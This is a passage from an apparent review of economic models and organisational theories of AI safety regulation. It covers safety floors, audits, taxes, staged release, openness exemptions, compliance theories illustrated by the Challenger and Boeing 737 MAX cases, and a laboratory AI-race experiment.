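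A further assumption is that the specialist can make up for anything the maker leaves out. In practice, as Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East, a software company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI. If the regulator tests for inherited weaknesses and the specialist cannot reach the floor alone, the maker would have to contribute or lose the sale. If the regulator doesn't test for them, the specialist could pass with a product that had become more dangerous.

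In the game, a floor on the maker alone never backfires. A rule that covers only hospitals, banks or other businesses that use AI carries a greater risk of backfiring. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to makers but set no floor. The EU AI Act puts duties on both general-purpose developers and companies that build applications, which is closer to the design that works best in the game. Those duties may still be set at the wrong levels, and Laufer says the game does not measure any existing law.

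### Competing customers, audits and subsidies

The effect of a rule on safety spending depends heavily on how a specialist reacts when its supplier cuts back. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each firm therefore has a target level of safety, beyond which further work would cost more than the accidents it prevents. The firm makes up any gap between the provider's safety work and that target, so it does more when the provider does less.

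Suppose the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 60 to each firm, so each firm adds 40. If the provider cuts its contribution to 30, each firm adds 70. In this model, a floor below the target, such as 90, changes nothing because every firm already reaches 100. A floor of 120 raises safety.

Tsoy attributes the different result to the cost assumptions in the earlier game and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest, more specifically, that the results differ because the two models assume different responses from business customers when a developer's safety work gets worse. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, a specialist that faces no rule adds the same amount however little the maker supplies, so a floor gives the maker a new way to shift work onto the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the firms already fill the gap without a rule, so a weak floor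 doesn't help the provider shift more work onto them. Neither paper has data on how business customers actually respond.

Tsoy's provider still tends to spend too little. Its safety work helps every firm at once, but each firm negotiates its own fee, and the fees do not pass the whole benefit back to the provider. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, yet separate negotiations don't get them there. Tsoy compares several remedies:

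- **Audits of the provider.** A required minimum for the provider never lowers total safety. While the firms are still topping up to their targets, a moderate minimum may not raise it either, because they cut their own work by as much. It does raise the industry's total profit, since the provider does the work once for everyone.
- **Fines for accidents.** Higher fines raise the level of safety that firms aim for, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.
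- **Subsidies for safety work.** While the firms are topping up, a subsidy to them raises total safety, whereas one to the provider may only replace work that they would have done. If the provider does all the work, the subsidy should go to the provider. Subsidies raise profits as well as safety, but they cost public money.

If a floor or an audit standard is too strict, firms may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but California's enforcement is far from perfect. The model also covers only ordinary errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and leaves out catastrophic risks, where a firm may not want to learn the right level of safety from its accidents.

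### Taxes and staged release

A government could charge a developer for the harm its AI does to other people, instead of setting a floor. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Its advantage is that the developer can choose the cheapest way to reduce the harm. But the developer and the government may disagree about how much harm to expect from AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) finds that taxes then fail to produce the best outcome, because the government cannot observe what the developer expects.

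In an invented example, an AI product is worth 10 per user, and the harm it does to others will be either 4 or 20. The government thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects harm of 12 and would rather hold the product back. The developer puts the chance of the lower figure at 90%, so it expects harm of 5.6.

If the government taxes actual harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay 5.6 of the 10 it earns and keep 4.4. It therefore releases the product, even though the government expects a net loss of 2. A tax on the harm the government expects works better here, because the developer would have to pay 12 to earn 10 and so holds the product back.

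But a tax on expected harm can lead to too much testing. Suppose a developer can pay 4 per eventual user for a trial with a limited group of users that would reveal the true harm. If the harm proves to be low, the tax drops to 4 and the developer earns 6 from a full release. The government thinks there is a 50% chance of low harm, so it values the trial at 3, which is less than the trial costs. The developer thinks the chance is 90%, so it values the trial at 5.4 and goes ahead. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on expected harm can align the final release decision but may cause too much experimentation. Their model assumes that developers are optimistic about what society will later conclude, which would explain the excess experimentation.

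They propose a staged release instead:

1. The regulator either approves the AI or requires a trial, and sets the number of users in the trial.
2. The regulator looks at the results, then either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI.

This achieves the best outcome in their model, because the regulator can act on its own estimate of the harm without knowing the developer's. The number of users matters because a larger trial is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people. In the model, the chance of learning something is

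(users in the trial / users needed for certainty)^α

where α is at most 1. If certainty takes 10,000 users and α is 0.5, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of producing information.

Financial regulators already work in a similar way. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies test new services on limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Regulators of self-driving cars have run pilot programmes in restricted areas. For AI, the EU's power to restrict or recall a model resembles the second stage, but none of the three state laws lets an official delay a release until a trial is complete.

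Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is "to ship product and learn". Their model partly supports this view, because releasing an AI to real users produces information. It also gives a reason not to let the developer alone decide how many users to start with, because an optimistic developer will underestimate the possible harm.

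The proposal has weaknesses too. The model defines the best outcome by society's beliefs, so a staged release can delay a useful product if the developer's optimism is justified. It has only one developer, so waiting never lets a rival get ahead. It also assumes that withdrawing the AI prevents all later harm, which would not be true if someone had stolen its weights during the trial.

### Rules that favour open release

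A developer that publishes its weights can't withdraw the model, because anyone can keep a copy. Some rules still encourage open release. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how such exemptions affect what developers release.

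Their game also has a maker and a specialist, but the maker now chooses how open to be, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). At low levels above 0, customers can use the AI only through the maker's own service. The regulator sets a threshold at which an AI counts as open, and a maker that stays below it bears a fixed regulatory cost. More openness improves the maker's reputation and saves it the expense of running the AI for customers, but the maker gives up fees and spends more on documentation.

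Without a rule, developers of strong AI models tend to keep them closed, because they can sell access without a specialist's improvements. Developers of weaker models often open them partly to make it cheaper for specialists to improve them. Qiu and colleagues point to Google, which has released less capable open models while keeping its best ones closed.

Because the regulatory cost disappears at the threshold, a maker may open its AI just enough to qualify. A stricter definition of openness can therefore lead it to choose a less open AI. In another invented example, a maker earns 10 at its preferred openness of 0.2, 8 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.8, and the regulatory cost for closed models is 3. With a threshold of 0.6, the maker chooses 0.6, because 8 is more than the 7 it would keep at 0.2. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.8, the maker returns to 0.2, because 7 is more than 5. To get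 it to 0.8, the regulator would also have to raise the cost for closed models above 5.

Qiu and colleagues find that the AI's initial performance determines when a higher cost or a stricter threshold significantly changes what the developer releases. A developer with a very strong model may earn so much from selling access that it would keep the model closed under either change.

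## Theories of how organisations decide and comply

The lawyers who read a new safety law are seldom the engineers who must act on it, but the models of racing and safety spending treat a developer as a single decision-maker. Sociologists and political scientists have studied such divisions within organisations for decades, mostly in older industries and in government, and their theories lead to different predictions about the same rule.

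Suppose a new law requires developers to test, before each release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One company has promised its customers a model on 1 June, but the tests will take until 15 June.

### Three images of the firm

Political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz set out three images of the firm in *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984). In each image, companies break rules for a different reason and the regulator has a different job.

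An **amoral calculator** is a company that breaks a rule when it expects complying to cost more than the penalty. If a two-week delay for required safety tests would cost $20 million and the managers expect a $100,000 penalty for skipping them, the company launches without testing. The regulator should act like a police officer with such a company, inspecting often and imposing penalties large enough to make breaking the rule more expensive than complying.

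A **political citizen** normally obeys the law, partly on principle, but resists rules it considers unreasonable. It might run the required tests for a new model but refuse to repeat them for an update that only changes the layout of a menu. The regulator then needs a politician's skills, to explain the rule and relax it where the company's objection is reasonable. A heavy fine for a harmless breach could make a cooperative company hostile.

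An **incompetent organisation** intends to comply but fails. Its lawyers might tell the public launch team about the required tests, while another team that has never heard of the law releases the model to business customers a week before the public launch. The regulator can help most by acting as a consultant and helping the company set up better procedures.

Kagan and Scholz thought that each image fits some violations, so a regulator that relies on only one will mishandle the rest. The violations look the same from outside, because in each case the company released an untested model. The company's response to enforcement is a better indication of which image fits. A larger fine should change a calculator's behaviour, and a better explanation should change a political citizen's. Without routine inspections, California is poorly equipped to act as the police officer.

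### Coalitions, routines and bargains

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe a company as a coalition of groups that want different things, not as a single decision-maker. The groups never fully settle their conflicts. Each pursues its own target, and the company deals with the most urgent target before turning to the next. An AI developer might concentrate on meeting a launch date in May, then turn to safety in July after an embarrassing failure.

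In Cyert and March's theory, a company's targets only have to be good enough, and it looks for something better only when it misses one. If its target is for the model to refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, it stops at 95, even if one more cheap day of training would bring the model to 99. A profit maximiser would compare the cost and benefit of that extra day, but this company never makes the comparison. When it does search, it starts close to what it already does, so its first response to the new law would probably be to extend an old test, even if the danger called for a new one. Targets shift with experience and with the results of similar companies, so a developer whose rivals pass at 90 may come to accept 90.

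Cyert and March also give a reason why safety spending might rise and fall with a company's finances. A prosperous company has slack, their term for money and staff beyond what it needs to keep its groups content. It can pay for two more weeks of testing without taking anything from the product team. When money is short, the teams have to compete for the resources needed to comply with the same law, even though the model is no safer than before.

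Graham Allison applied similar ideas to governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba to the same layout as sites at home and at first did little to hide them, which made it easier for American analysts to recognise them in aerial photographs. A government that wanted secrecy would hardly have chosen to do this. Allison's organisational-process model attributes it to routine, with the crews building the sites the way they always had. The release checklist is the equivalent routine in an AI company. If nobody adds the biological tests to it, the launch may go ahead without them even if the chief executive supports the law. Once the tests are on the list, staff may keep running them long after the law has stopped applying.

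In Allison's other alternative, a decision results from bargaining between people with different jobs and different amounts of power. The head of product wants to launch on 1 June, and the head of safety wants 15 June plus two weeks for repairs. They settle on a release to selected customers on 1 June, which neither had proposed. A legal duty strengthens the head of safety's position, because the company's chief lawyer has to take her side or explain why not. The effect should be larger where the person responsible for that duty can also stop a launch.

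Compliance may benefit a company but not the people who have to do it. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* (Foorthuis, 2012), a review of 134 publications, makes this point about departments, projects and individual staff. A product manager whose bonus depends on a June release can gain from skipping tests that the company would be wise to run.

### Imitation and compliance on paper

When nobody knows what works, copying a respected rival is an easy way to look responsible. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argue that imitation is one of three reasons organisations become alike. The others are pressure from governments or powerful partners, and professional norms that staff learn in the same schools and carry from job to job. All three probably affect frontier developers. Under the new testing law, the theory predicts that most companies will copy the first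 credible set of tests that a leading rival publishes. Those tests would then spread quickly whether or not they were good.

Similar safety frameworks don't prove that companies copied each other, because SB 53 requires every large developer to cover the same ten subjects. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum describes a mistake of this kind in earlier research. Many studies treated similarity between organisations as the cause of practices spreading, when it is a possible result.

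Companies with the same policies may also behave differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many offices, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper. Having them brings trust and money whether or not they work. But general rules often fit badly with daily work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore decouple their rules from practice, so staff can do whatever the job seems to need.

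Organisations can keep this up by measuring activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals count treatments and avoid information about cures. A developer could similarly report how many biological tests it ran and leave out how many dangers it removed. The theory also predicts that organisations will try to keep inspections few and superficial. Government agencies and accrediting bodies often cooperate because it is easier to accept credentials at face value. Illinois's yearly audits could become ceremonial in the same way, with auditors checking only that each document exists.

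Decoupling is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers can tell within days whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help a terrorist, so the same company could control quality tightly and safety loosely. Meyer and Rowan stress that people in decoupled organisations usually act in good faith and often solve problems informally, but they take no position on whether such organisations work well overall.

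Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that compliance on paper can eventually change the law. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *110*, a podcast episode on her research, recounts how employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant, and how the measures that best displayed effort spread among them. Courts then began to adopt employers' ideas of compliance, so a grievance procedure could count in a company's favour even if it did little for the staff who used it.

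*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identifies three conditions that encourage this: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. AI safety law meets all three. SB 53 names subjects without setting thresholds, there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and developers rely on lawyers and consultants to tell them what the law requires. If Edelman's pattern holds, courts will come to judge developers by whether they have the documents that developers themselves have made standard. An agreed measure of results would make this less likely, but one is very hard to find for rare disasters.

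### How exceptions become normal

A company can also drift away from a rule it once followed carefully. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes such a drift at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts aboard. The joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were sealed with rubber rings, which the designers expected to stay undamaged. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. After each safe return, a little more damage seemed ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

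Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules and recorded their reasons, whereas many people had assumed that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Her explanation differs from both amoral calculation and decoupling because the people involved believed their checks were working.

An AI company might set a limit of 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 requests. A model gives 6, and the team reads all 6, finds them harmless and approves the release. The next model gives 8, which seems close to the 6 that caused no trouble. A few releases later the team accepts 15, although nobody decided to triple the limit. The absence of accidents is only weak evidence that the releases were safe. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten releases in a row without one.

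One prediction is that companies will comply with a new rule at first and then grant themselves small exceptions, each with a sensible explanation. SB 53 could create a public record of this gradual loosening, because developers must publicly justify material changes to their safety frameworks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Outsiders need a company's internal records to tell these explanations apart, and AI developers rarely release theirs. Investigators obtained such records from Boeing after two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called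 it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing played down the threat and kept planning a completely new aircraft. In the spring of 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing chose to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Cyert and March expect a company to act this way, searching for a solution only when it is about to miss a target and then looking close to what it already has. The threat of losing a major customer also explains why Boeing's response resembled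 Airbus's, without any theory of imitation.

The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

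Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required such training. Southwest came to hold 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. At a meeting in June 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Amoral calculation explains this episode well. AI developers have a similar incentive to call a change minor, because SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" model.

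The calculation went wrong, however. By January 2020 the whole fleet had been grounded for ten months, and Boeing itself recommended simulator training.

**What the decision-makers knew.** A company can weigh the costs and benefits of complying only if its decision-makers have the facts, and some of Boeing's senior managers didn't. In March 2016 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He told investigators that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also didn't know that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a delay the pilot considered "catastrophic". Teal had to approve key design decisions, but he supervised no engineers.

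Allison's organisational-process model and the image of the incompetent organisation both explain Boeing's handling of MCAS better than calculation does. Boeing didn't repeat its failure analysis after redesigning the system. Within hours of the redesign's approval, FAA officials who knew nothing about it agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, so they may have been part of a plan to avoid pilot training or separate routines that nobody compared.

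Allison's bargaining model fits several episodes in Boeing's 737 programme, where the people responsible for the schedule had the power to decide and those who wanted caution could only argue for it. In 2013 an engineer proposed an extra indicator of airspeed, but managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In 2018 a plant supervisor, Ed Pierson, told the 737's general manager that the military would stop production over safety problems like the plant's. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Senior staff kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

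**Certification by the maker.** The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives, who were supposed to act on the regulator's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding representatives reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule had required it to share the documents.

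This is close to what Meyer and Rowan describe, because the check was formally independent but the people doing it depended on the company they were checking. The history of one cockpit alert shows how a mistake can turn into decoupling. The FAA had certified an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software fault disabled it on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing's own test missed the fault in 2015. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and one of the authorised representatives consented. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert, and the manual it gave Lion Air, the airline in that crash, still described the alert as if it worked.

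Boeing and the FAA both said that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence against the rules, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed. It also attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated. In several cases, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

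The other theories explain less. Boeing behaved a little like a political citizen when it openly asked the FAA to excuse the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, arguing that one would be costly and impractical, and the FAA agreed. Vaughan's theory may explain why the 10-second result led no one to change the design, even though it appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. But the shuttle engineers had reported their exceptions to their superiors, whereas Boeing's result reached neither the chief engineer nor the regulator.

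Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed, so we can't use the case to estimate how often the same pressures do no harm. It does suggest that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for financial reasons, and that people who could have acted on the danger didn't see it because responsibility was divided. A larger fine might have made Boeing less determined to avoid the training, but Teal still would not have known how MCAS worked.

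### Whether only profit maximisers survive

Some critics of self-regulation accept that companies have conflicts and routines but argue that these hardly matter at the frontier of AI. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can pay for. These backers want a return, so they would do better to fund a rival if they suspected that a developer might withhold a finished model for the public good. A developer therefore has to act to maximise profit, whatever its founders believe, or it will lose its chips and then its researchers. On this view, safety frameworks and unusual corporate structures survive only as long as they cost little.

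Under this argument, developers may still do safety work that is profitable, for example because it makes a model more reliable for customers or helps avoid lawsuits. They would do much less to reduce dangers that mainly affect outsiders.

The best evidence for it comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Within five days, this pressure had forced the board, whose duty was to a public mission, to reinstate him. However, the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not tried to delay a product, so the episode is better evidence of who held power than of whether investors punish caution.

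Founder control is an exception to the argument. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and the company can pay for chips from its large advertising income, so neither shareholders nor suppliers can easily force him to maximise profit. He could use that freedom to be either more careful or less careful. A founder who hates losing may keep racing after a profit maximiser would have stopped, like the teams with high "enmity" in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

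Public-benefit status offers limited protection because it allows a company to be cautious without requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public-benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This makes a costly delay easier to defend in court. But under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic also has a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change that arrangement.

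Pressure from staff can work for or against a company's commercial interests. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But the contract was small relative to Google's income, and a profit-maximising company might also have given it up to keep scarce researchers. In 2023 OpenAI staff used the same power to bring back the chief executive, and many of them held equity whose value depended on the company's success.

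The argument therefore describes a convincing tendency, but it does not hold in every case. Backers have less control when money is plentiful and several are competing to invest. Even in a harsh market, a company can survive without earning the largest possible profit, as the economist Armen Alchian pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Companies will probably still show less voluntary restraint when it becomes expensive. As in the race models, common rules avoid this problem if regulators enforce them.

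### Evidence that would count against each theory

Almost any of these theories can explain a single decision after the fact. A delayed launch, for example, might reflect principle, fear of a lawsuit or a missing signature. The theories are easier to test if researchers specify in advance an observation that each one could not easily explain.

| Theory | Prediction under a new safety rule | Observation that would count against it |
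|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | The developer complies only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost | It keeps up expensive compliance that nobody outside could check or reward |
| Political citizen | It follows rules that seem reasonable and openly contests the others | It secretly breaks a rule that its managers consider reasonable |
| Incompetent organisation | It tries to comply but overlooks some duties | Managers knew about the violation and chose it |
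| Coalition with good-enough targets (Cyert and March) | It adapts existing tests until they reach the target, then stops | It keeps improving well beyond the target without a failure or outside pressure |
| Organisational process (Allison) | It does what its release procedures say, and these change slowly | Teams change their practice at once, before anyone rewrites the procedures |
| Bargaining (Allison) | The result depends on who has the power to stop a launch | Giving that power to the safety team changes no disputed decision |
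| Imitation (DiMaggio and Powell) | It copies the methods of respected rivals | Developers that are equally unsure what works keep using very different methods |
| Decoupling and symbolic compliance | It publishes the right documents and keeps inspectors away from daily work | Surprise inspections find that staff follow the policy even when this is costly |
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | It complies at first, then accepts larger and larger exceptions | Small failures repeatedly lead it to tighten its limits |
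| Survival of profit maximisers | It keeps safety measures beyond the rule only while they pay | It repeatedly gives up large profits for safety and still keeps its funding and its place at the frontier |

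## Experiments and surveys on perceived payoffs

Perceived payoffs are hard to compare with actual ones, because outsiders seldom know what a company expected to gain from a decision or what it would have gained by deciding differently. In a laboratory game, researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they can compare players' choices with the ones that would have served them best. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play rival companies racing to develop a technology.

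### A race between strangers

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. The players were in their late twenties on average, and 44% came from South Africa. Each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on their choices.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average race should last nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. Players also earned a few points in each round:

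| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could still lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

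In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both choose Unsafe in the same five rounds, each has 64 points but a 50% chance of losing them, so each can expect only 32. But if one player always chooses Safe, the other can win by choosing Unsafe once, and can then expect about 99 points. The pair does best when both always choose Safe, but each player has an incentive to choose Unsafe once.

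The winner can also expect fewer points than the loser. A player who chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds can expect only about 12 points from beating a rival who starts with Safe and then copies them. The losing rival keeps 16.6 points, because the risk falls only on players who win or tie.

### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, with a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The researchers measured taste for risk by having each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70,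 but this choice did not predict behaviour in the race.

The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing these players' behaviour. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups (d = 0.34 and 0.32). However, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of players in the 60% risk group and 43% in the 90% risk group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

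The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In one of their models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 70%. The effect is weaker in the type of model they had originally planned to use, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. In that model, the probability rises from 50% to about 57% for a player whose own last choice was Safe.

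The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

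Even the copying may not be entirely a response to the other player's latest move, because the players influenced each other from the start and could have ended up behaving alike anyway. Pairing people with a computer that chose at random would settle this.

### From players to companies

The experiment gives some support to race models in which developers respond to what their rivals do. It also suggests that people can respond weakly to a large change in risk, even when they know the exact figures and have passed a test on the rules. But the experiment had no comparison group of people playing alone, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices.

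The loss in the game was an accident that harmed only the player, and there was no regulator, so the similar behaviour at 60% and 90% is poor evidence that larger fines would fail. The players also decided alone, with only a few pounds at stake. The analysis has no figures for what players expected to earn, so it can't distinguish those who misjudged their chances from those who took a gamble they understood.

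### Misjudging a rival

Players in the experiment could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. AI developers can test a rival's released models, but they have to guess what the rival is using internally. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how knowledge of a rival's capability affects safety when two states are developing a military technology. An AI company faces a similar choice between speed and safety.

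The model extends the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Each side's performance is again its capability minus its safety level, but the side with the higher performance no longer wins for certain. If the two performances are a and b, the first side wins with probability

e^(m × a) / (e^(m × a) + e^(m × b))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning. As m becomes very large, the side with the higher performance almost always wins. If both sides also know the gap in capability, their safety levels approach

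leader's safety = gap / enmity (or 1, if the result is above 1)

follower's safety = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.45. If both sides know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.50 and its rival chooses 0.05. The model doesn't include mistaken beliefs, but its formulas can be used to calculate what happens if the leader misjudges the gap while its rival knows the true gap and assumes the leader does too.

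| Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (correct) | 0.50 | Leader, narrowly | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.18 (overestimates the rival) | 0.20 | Leader | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.72 (underestimates the rival) | 0.80 | Rival | 95% | 0.005 |

A leader that overestimates its rival gives up safety to win a race it would have won anyway. Its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and it may never find out that it made a mistake. Underestimating the rival is even worse in this example, because the leader loses to a less careful rival. A leader that is unsure of the gap therefore has some reason to assume its rival is close behind. These mistakes matter less when luck has more influence on who wins.

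Emery-Xu and colleagues show that openness about capability raises the danger, as Armstrong and colleagues found it can, only when the race is very decisive. In less decisive races openness tends to help, because two sides that learn they are far apart in capability can take fewer risks. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, both sides knowing each other's capability is safer than each knowing only its own, as long as m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6.

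One historical example is the "missile gap" of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and by 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. The mistake probably sped up the early American programme, but it can't explain the whole build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth.

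### What companies know about penalties

The best evidence on whether managers know the penalties they face comes from older industries. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed what companies in polluting industries knew about penalties against other companies. They chose eight cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a Kentucky chemical plant paid an $850,000 penalty after a corroded pipe released about 24,000 gallons of sulphuric acid solution and 1,000 residents had to leave the area. The researchers then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

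Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. Most (89%) could recall at least one fine against another company. But the typical respondent remembered only eight nationwide from the past year or two, while Louisiana alone had 31 in a single year.

When the researchers described the case as a hypothetical and asked how large the fine might be, 68% of those who gave a figure guessed about ten times too low, and 4% guessed about ten times too high. Among people who had heard of the case, 59% still guessed too low. The median estimate of the chance of being caught was 70%, but answers ranged from almost 0 to 100%. A manager who assumes a 70% chance of being caught and mistakes a $1 million fine for a $100,000 one expects to lose $70,000 instead of $700,000.

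The survey found no clear link between how likely or large managers expected a fine to be and whether their facility had acted after hearing of a penalty elsewhere. Deterrence theory predicts that managers who see a greater risk will do more to comply. Still, 63% said they had acted at some point. Most of these had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all facilities had changed equipment. Managers who could describe specific cases were more likely to have acted.

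Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty mainly reminds companies to check their own procedures, and reassures those that already comply that cheats get caught. This fits the political citizen and the incompetent organisation better than the amoral calculator. But the answers came from compliance staff describing their own diligence, and acting on a case may have helped them remember it.

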